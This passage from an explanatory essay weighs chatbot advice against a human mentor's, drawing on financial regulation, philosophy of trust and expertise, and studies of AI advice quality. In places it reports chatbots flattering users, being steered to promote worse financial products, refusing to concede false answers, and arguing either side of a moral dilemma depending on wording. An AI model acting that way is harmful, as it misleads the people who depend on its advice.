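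Financial law is stricter. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a chatbot that recommends a particular fund based on someone's circumstances would generally be giving investment advice. The firm must then act in the client's best interests, as if an employee had given the advice. The law also forbids firms to reward staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a similar rule applies to programming a chatbot to favour a product.

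In the United States, brokers who make recommendations to ordinary investors must consider costs and reasonable alternatives, and can't meet this duty through disclosure alone. These rules cover regulated financial firms, and there is no obvious equivalent for a general chatbot that recommends an employer or a companion app that recommends leaving a partner.

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's law requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires break reminders for users the operator knows are minors. Both laws require a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. As passed, neither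 law limits sycophancy or requires operators to reveal who profits from a chatbot's recommendations.

### Safeguards can also block good advice

The influence that makes a chatbot dangerous can also make it useful. Boissin and colleagues' chatbot, for example, weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. In the fund experiment, only 28.1% of the people for whom Provider A was better chose it without advice. When a chatbot promoted it, the share rose to 74.4% with the neutral version and 85.6% with the bank's. A warning that made these people ignore the chatbot would have left most of them with the worse fund.

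This is a good argument against trying to make all AI advice less persuasive, but not for letting whoever runs the AI choose its aims. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot helped people only when it had been randomly assigned to promote the right fund. They also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues whose title reports that language models "Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies", the reverse of what Boissin and colleagues' chatbot did.

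A better safeguard would block only bad recommendations. Greubel and colleagues propose a check that blocks a financial product if an equivalent one would never leave the client worse off and would sometimes leave them better off, unless the firm can document a reason specific to the client. In their experiment, this check would have blocked every recommendation of the worse fund and none of the better one. They also suggest reviewing advice that customers rate unusually poorly. But people rated the neutral chatbot 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one, so many were probably satisfied with bad advice.

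The product check works because one fund is better whatever happens to the market. Neither of the student's job offers is better in every respect, since one may pay more while the student may learn more at the other. A regulator could still forbid secret payments for recommending an employer, but no automatic check could determine which offer the student should accept.

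## When should an AI's advice be trusted over a mentor's?

The student with two job offers trusted the lecturer more but followed the chatbot. Experiments show that people often do this, but not whether they are right to. That depends on what makes an adviser worth trusting, and on how someone who can't check the advice could recognize such an adviser. Philosophers studied both questions about human advisers long before chatbots existed.

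### Can people trust an AI, or only rely on it?

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), argues that trusting people means depending on their good will, while relying on them may only mean depending on their habits or self-interest. After a case of poisoned food, customers may rely on a shopkeeper to guard the shelves because another poisoning would hurt profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also believe the shopkeeper wants them to be safe. In another of Baier's examples, Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

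Baier holds that trust is reasonable when someone has good grounds for confidence in another's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) summarises two more demanding views. Russell Hardin requires a belief that the trusted person's interests include one's own. Karen Jones requires an expectation that the trusted person will be moved to act by the thought that someone is counting on them. The lecturer could meet both conditions. A chatbot can write what a caring lecturer would write, but it is much less clear that the thought of someone counting on it moves it to act.

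Some philosophers consider trust in a machine a category mistake because only a person can betray us. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports this view and suggests that "reliance" is a less awkward word. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) expresses doubt that a tool can have the commitments and obligations that would make it trustworthy, but accepts honesty as a fair standard for AI systems that people treat as proper objects of trust.

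Everyone in this dispute accepts that people feel trust towards chatbots, but they disagree about whether the feeling makes sense. If it doesn't, the student needs other grounds for following a chatbot, such as its accuracy and its owner's interest in giving good advice. Baier's customers are in a similar position when they rely on the profit motive, which protects them only while their safety is good for business. Good will isn't enough on its own either. In her lectures *Trust*, Baier includes belief in the other person's competence as part of trust, and a lecturer who cares about the student may know nothing about share options.

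Baier also says that we trust a person with something in particular, so a babysitter who paints the nursery purple has overstepped, however good the intention. The student therefore doesn't have to pick one adviser for the whole decision. They could trust the lecturer with their doubts about working in a tiny team and rely on the chatbot to explain a clause in the contract.

People can also trust the right adviser for no good reason. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that philosophers use "well-grounded" for what psychologists call calibrated trust, and "justified" for trust that rests on good indications. A student who picks the more accurate adviser by tossing a coin has trust that is well-grounded but not justified. If a very careful fraud deceives the student, that trust may be justified without being well-grounded.

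### How can a novice choose between experts?

Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on an expert as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks it needn't be, and considers what a novice can do when two experts disagree about something the novice can't judge. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- what third parties think of the two experts, including the institutions that gave them their credentials
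- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Novices can't assess most of an expert's claims, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other has no reply. Goldman treats this as some evidence of greater expertise. He gives much less weight to speed and smoothness, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also have. Chatbots are fast and smooth on nearly every subject, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments GPT-5 never conceded when defending a false answer. The student would learn more by showing the chatbot's argument to the lecturer, and the lecturer's reply to the chatbot, than by judging how well either argues alone.

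Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's opinion. Goldman shows with probability theory that a second expert's agreement counts as evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the second expert agrees 90% of the time in both cases, their agreement is worthless. If they agree 90% of the time when the first is right but only 30% when the first is wrong, their agreement triples the odds that the first is right.

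In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A student who asks three chatbots should still be cautious about counting their answers as three separate opinions, because models trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes. If the lecturer also asked a chatbot, the lecturer's opinion is no more independent than the chatbots' answers.

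Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The student may know that the engineering firm funds the lecturer's laboratory, but it is harder to find out whether anyone pays the chatbot's owner, and harder still to notice a bias that every chatbot shares.

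Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can use them even when they can't judge an expert's answers at first, because those answers may become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will see whether it happens. Likewise, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair.

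It takes years to find out whether career advice was good, and people who get no feedback are poor at spotting a bad adviser. A student may be able to ask a lecturer's former students how the lecturer's advice turned out. A chatbot's record is harder to use because its owner may replace the model behind it, and the new model may have different strengths.

### Should an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

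A student who has found the better adviser still has to decide how far to follow it. Zagzebski (2014) writes in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* was meant to defend belief on authority against the modern assumption that each person is their own highest authority. In the book, Zagzebski argues for what she calls preemption, in which an authority's word replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. For example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may still have a reason to keep going, such as being in a hurry, but sets that reason aside.

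An authority in this sense is anyone a conscientious person would let search for the truth on their behalf. Zagzebski allows that an authority can also be an object or even a strategy, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. So a chatbot could qualify even if it has no good will.

The main argument for preemption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a person knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do. If they follow the authority only when its opinion outweighs their own, they will sometimes overrule it, and in those cases they will make mistakes at their own, higher rate. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People bet on green about 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 ×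 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects preemption, the view that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons for belief. Under preemption, someone who regards a pastor as a moral authority would have to accept the pastor's word that women are morally inferior to men, whatever evidence they had against it. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can end someone's authority. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient should stop treating the doctor as a guide to health. But Lackey points out that the patient can recognize the prescription as outrageous only by comparing it with everything else they know, which preemption rules out.

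Lackey also thinks Raz's argument proves too little. A person could do as well as the rats by weighing the authority's opinion very heavily, without setting anything aside. They could do better by following the authority except when they know it is wrong. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, which is the student's situation. And someone who later loses faith in their only authority has little to rely on, because they have had no reason to gather evidence of their own. This would be a serious problem for a person who had consulted a single chatbot for years.

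Raz's argument holds in one limited case. Suppose an authority is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a novice on 60%, their errors are independent, and the novice can't tell which of their own answers are more reliable. When the two disagree, the authority is right 73% of the time, so the novice should always defer. But people often do know where they are strong. The student can't value share options but knows that they hate working alone. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) takes an intermediate position, accepting that preemption is central to authority but rejecting Zagzebski's attempt to justify it by analogy with political authority.

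Lackey wants people to treat experts as jurors treat expert witnesses, as sources of evidence to weigh. People can judge an expert partly by how well the expert explains, listens and answers questions, which they can assess even when they can't tell who is right. This is a sensible way to choose a hospital ethics consultant, Lackey's own example. It is riskier with chatbots, because a chatbot can explain patiently and clearly while being wrong. Lackey also requires some reliability, but that brings back Goldman's problem of how to tell whether an expert is reliable.

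### How much weight should each adviser get?

When both advisers give a number, the student can extend the rule for weighing an adviser's estimate against one's own to allow for errors that are related. Suppose neither adviser tends to guess too high or too low. Let *a* be the AI's typical error, *m* the mentor's, and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if their errors rise and fall together perfectly. If the AI gets weight *w* and the mentor gets the rest, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

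*w*²*a*² + (1 − *w*)²*m*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r*·*a*·*m*

and it is smallest when

*w* = (*m*² − *r*·*a*·*m*) / (*a*² + *m*² − 2*r*·*a*·*m*)

Suppose an AI's typical error is 10 and a mentor's is 20. If their errors are independent, the AI's weight is 400/500 = 0.8. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the AI's weight is 300/300 = 1, and the mentor's estimate adds nothing.

This partly resolves the dispute about preemption for numerical estimates. Following one adviser completely is best when *r* equals *a*/*m*, and otherwise some mixture does better. When *r* is higher than that, the formula gives the AI a weight above 1, which means moving past the AI's estimate, away from the mentor's. Few people could know the correlation well enough to risk that, so just following the AI would be safer.

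Suppose the AI's estimates also lean by 20 towards what the user wants to hear. Its average squared error rises from 100 to 100 + 20² = 500. If the errors are independent, the AI's weight falls to 400/900, or about 0.44, so the mentor should get more weight than the AI.

| Situation | Best weight on the AI | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no bias | 0.8 | 8.9 |
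| Correlation of 0.5, no bias | 1 | 10 |
| Independent errors, AI leans by 20 | 0.44 | 14.9 |
| Independent errors, both lean by 20 the same way | 0.8 | 21.9 |

In the last row, the AI's weight returns to 0.8, but only because the mentor no longer offers any protection against the bias. Both advisers now flatter the student, and no way of averaging their advice removes the flattery, so the student would do better to find someone willing to disappoint them.

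Suppose the chatbot estimates that the start-up job will pay $160,000 in ten years, and the lecturer estimates $110,000. The combined estimate is $150,000 with a weight of 0.8 on the chatbot and $132,000 with a weight of 0.44. If the student doesn't notice the bias and keeps using 0.8, the typical error is $18,300, only slightly less than the $20,000 they would get by ignoring the chatbot.

A student who knew the size of the bias could subtract it and go back to a weight of 0.8. They usually know its direction, because they know what they want to hear. To estimate its size, they could ask once as someone keen on the start-up and once, in a new conversation, as someone who hopes to avoid it. If the answers are 160 and 120, the chatbot's answer probably shifts by about 20 towards what the user wants to hear, and 140 is a better estimate than either. Repeating the original question wouldn't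 reveal the bias, because every answer would be biased in the same direction.

People rarely know the three quantities the rule requires, and a choice between two jobs isn't a numerical estimate. The rule is most useful for showing which facts about an adviser should raise or lower the weight given to the advice.

### What a mentor knows and what an AI knows

A mentor's private knowledge of the person is probably the strongest reason to give the mentor more weight. After three years, the lecturer may have noticed that the student stops asking for help when stuck, which could be disastrous in a company of twelve. The chatbot has only what the student types, so it may miss whatever the student hasn't noticed or won't admit. If private knowledge cut the lecturer's typical error from 20 to 10, an unbiased chatbot's weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. That knowledge should also make the two advisers'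 errors less similar, which makes asking both more useful.

The lecturer also has a stake in the outcome and will have to face the student if the advice goes badly, which is a reason to be careful and to admit ignorance. Kumar and colleagues worry that people may stop asking each other for advice and instead ask AI that nobody can meaningfully hold to account.

But a stake can also distort advice. The lecturer may want to keep a good research assistant, please the firm that funds the laboratory, or avoid being surpassed by a former student. A chatbot has no career to protect and no reason to envy the student, although the company that runs it has its own interests.

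A chatbot can also draw on far more writing about employment contracts than an engineering lecturer is likely to read, which should reduce its errors on questions whose answers are publicly available. It is available at any hour and will answer a twentieth follow-up question. In practice, availability may matter more than accuracy, because a mentor the student can't reach before the deadline can't influence the decision.

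### How good is AI advice?

The rule doesn't cover how accurate real chatbots are. The study behind Knowledge at Wharton's account of people's willingness to take an AI's advice also tested the quality of that advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 respond to 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. They gave it one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. All the letters appeared after GPT-4's release, so it couldn't have learned Appiah's answers.

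The judges were 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 business students and 100 members of the public, none of whom knew who wrote each answer. Those who rated single answers found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful, and Appiah's true lead is unlikely to be more than about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Those who compared two answers chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The share was 59.6% among the public, 55.5% among the experts and 51.3% among the business students, and only the public's preference was statistically significant on its own. Only 11 experts made these comparisons, so the study doesn't establish that experts consider the AI as good as Appiah.

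The figures that Knowledge at Wharton reported come from the main experiment, which had 642 participants. People favoured the AI more often once they had read the answers, and more often still when they didn't know the sources. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the first increase may be partly due to a change of question, because people who hadn't seen the answers said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. The second increase doesn't have this problem, and it shows a modest penalty for the AI label.

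Readers were more likely to turn against the AI after seeing its answers to four of the dilemmas, such as whether to move unattended beach gear. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest, and Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

Other comparisons also favour AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes one in which 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the same column. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, though no more nuanced. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of those columns may have been in the model's training data.

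According to Penn Today, Appiah attributes the results to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If he is right, readers may rate the AI highly because its advice matches what most people already think. Such advice is good on many everyday questions, but readers would also prefer the average view when it is wrong.

Kumar and colleagues' comparison with Reddit has a similar weakness. Experienced advisers ranked the AI replies above popular Reddit comments, and by a wider margin when they considered the benefit over several months. They often recognised that the replies came from AI and still preferred them. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on most qualities, although GPT-5 seemed slightly less sycophantic.

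A follow-up with 49 similar raters suggests that thoroughness, or just length, explained much of the result. The researchers had an AI revise the top Reddit comments in two ways. In one, the AI found and filled gaps, which raised the average length from 113 words to 317. In the other, it made the changes that the first group of raters had asked for, and the average was 120 words. The new raters ranked the long versions first for overall quality and the short ones last, even though the short ones followed suggestions from people with the same kinds of jobs as theirs.

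Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the advice. In *Me vs. the machine?*, researchers showed people the same ChatGPT advice under two labels. People rated it less effective and lower in quality when they knew ChatGPT had written it.

None of these studies followed anyone who took the advice, so they measured how good it looked rather than how well it worked. These can differ. Luettgau and colleagues found that a chatbot's personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being, though most people said they had followed it. The human advisers were also answering strangers and had the same information as the AI, which was a letter for Appiah and a post for the Reddit users. The studies therefore give some reason to prefer a chatbot to a stranger on the internet, but they don't test advice from a mentor who knows the person privately.

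### When each adviser deserves more weight

| The AI deserves more weight when | The mentor deserves more weight when |
|---|---|
| the answer depends on public facts or calculation | the answer depends on how this person behaves, or on people and places the mentor knows |
| it has done well on similar questions with known answers | the mentor has seen how the same advice worked out for others |
| it gives the same answer whichever outcome the user seems to want | the user badly wants one answer and the mentor is willing to give the other |
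| the mentor gains from one of the options | the AI's owner gains from one of the options |
| the mentor is repeating something from the same sources | the mentor reached a view independently |

Most real decisions have some parts better suited to an AI's advice and others better suited to a mentor's. The student could rely mainly on the chatbot for the tax treatment of share options and mainly on the lecturer for how well the student would cope with a chaotic employer. If the two advisers disagree about the same part, the student should find out what each knows that the other doesn't before deciding how much weight to give each.

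### Questions with no answer to check against

Some parts of a decision have no true answer, or none that anyone can check. The value of the start-up's shares in ten years will eventually be public, and the student will learn whether they enjoy whichever of the two jobs they take. But they may never learn how much income they should give up to live near an ailing parent. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that we have no independent check on who is a moral expert. Without one, track records don't help, calibration has no meaning, and the weighting rule has no error to reduce.

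People readily follow advice on such questions. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), 1,269 Americans read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice came with or without reasons, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor", and was worded identically for both sources. The participants then judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. The table shows how many judged it right.

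| Advice | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in favour | 70% | 77% |
| Moral advisor, in favour | 75% | 78% |
| ChatGPT, against | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, against | 18% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, while neither the reasons nor the source had a significant effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that lets them escape an uncomfortable choice. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many people changed their minds. But if reasons made no difference, people were not weighing the advice as Lackey recommends.

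The same version of ChatGPT gave both pieces of advice, arguing for or against the sacrifice depending on how the researchers worded the question. Its recommendation was therefore no guide to which answer was better. Later versions declined to take a side on this dilemma, but the student can run the same test on any question of values by rewording it and asking again. A mentor's view might be more consistent, but it can still be wrong, or right only for someone who shares the mentor's values.

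On such questions, an adviser can still help by pointing out something the student has overlooked, such as how often they would really visit the parent. The student can judge that point without knowing whether the adviser is reliable about right and wrong, and it doesn't matter much whether the lecturer or the chatbot raises it.
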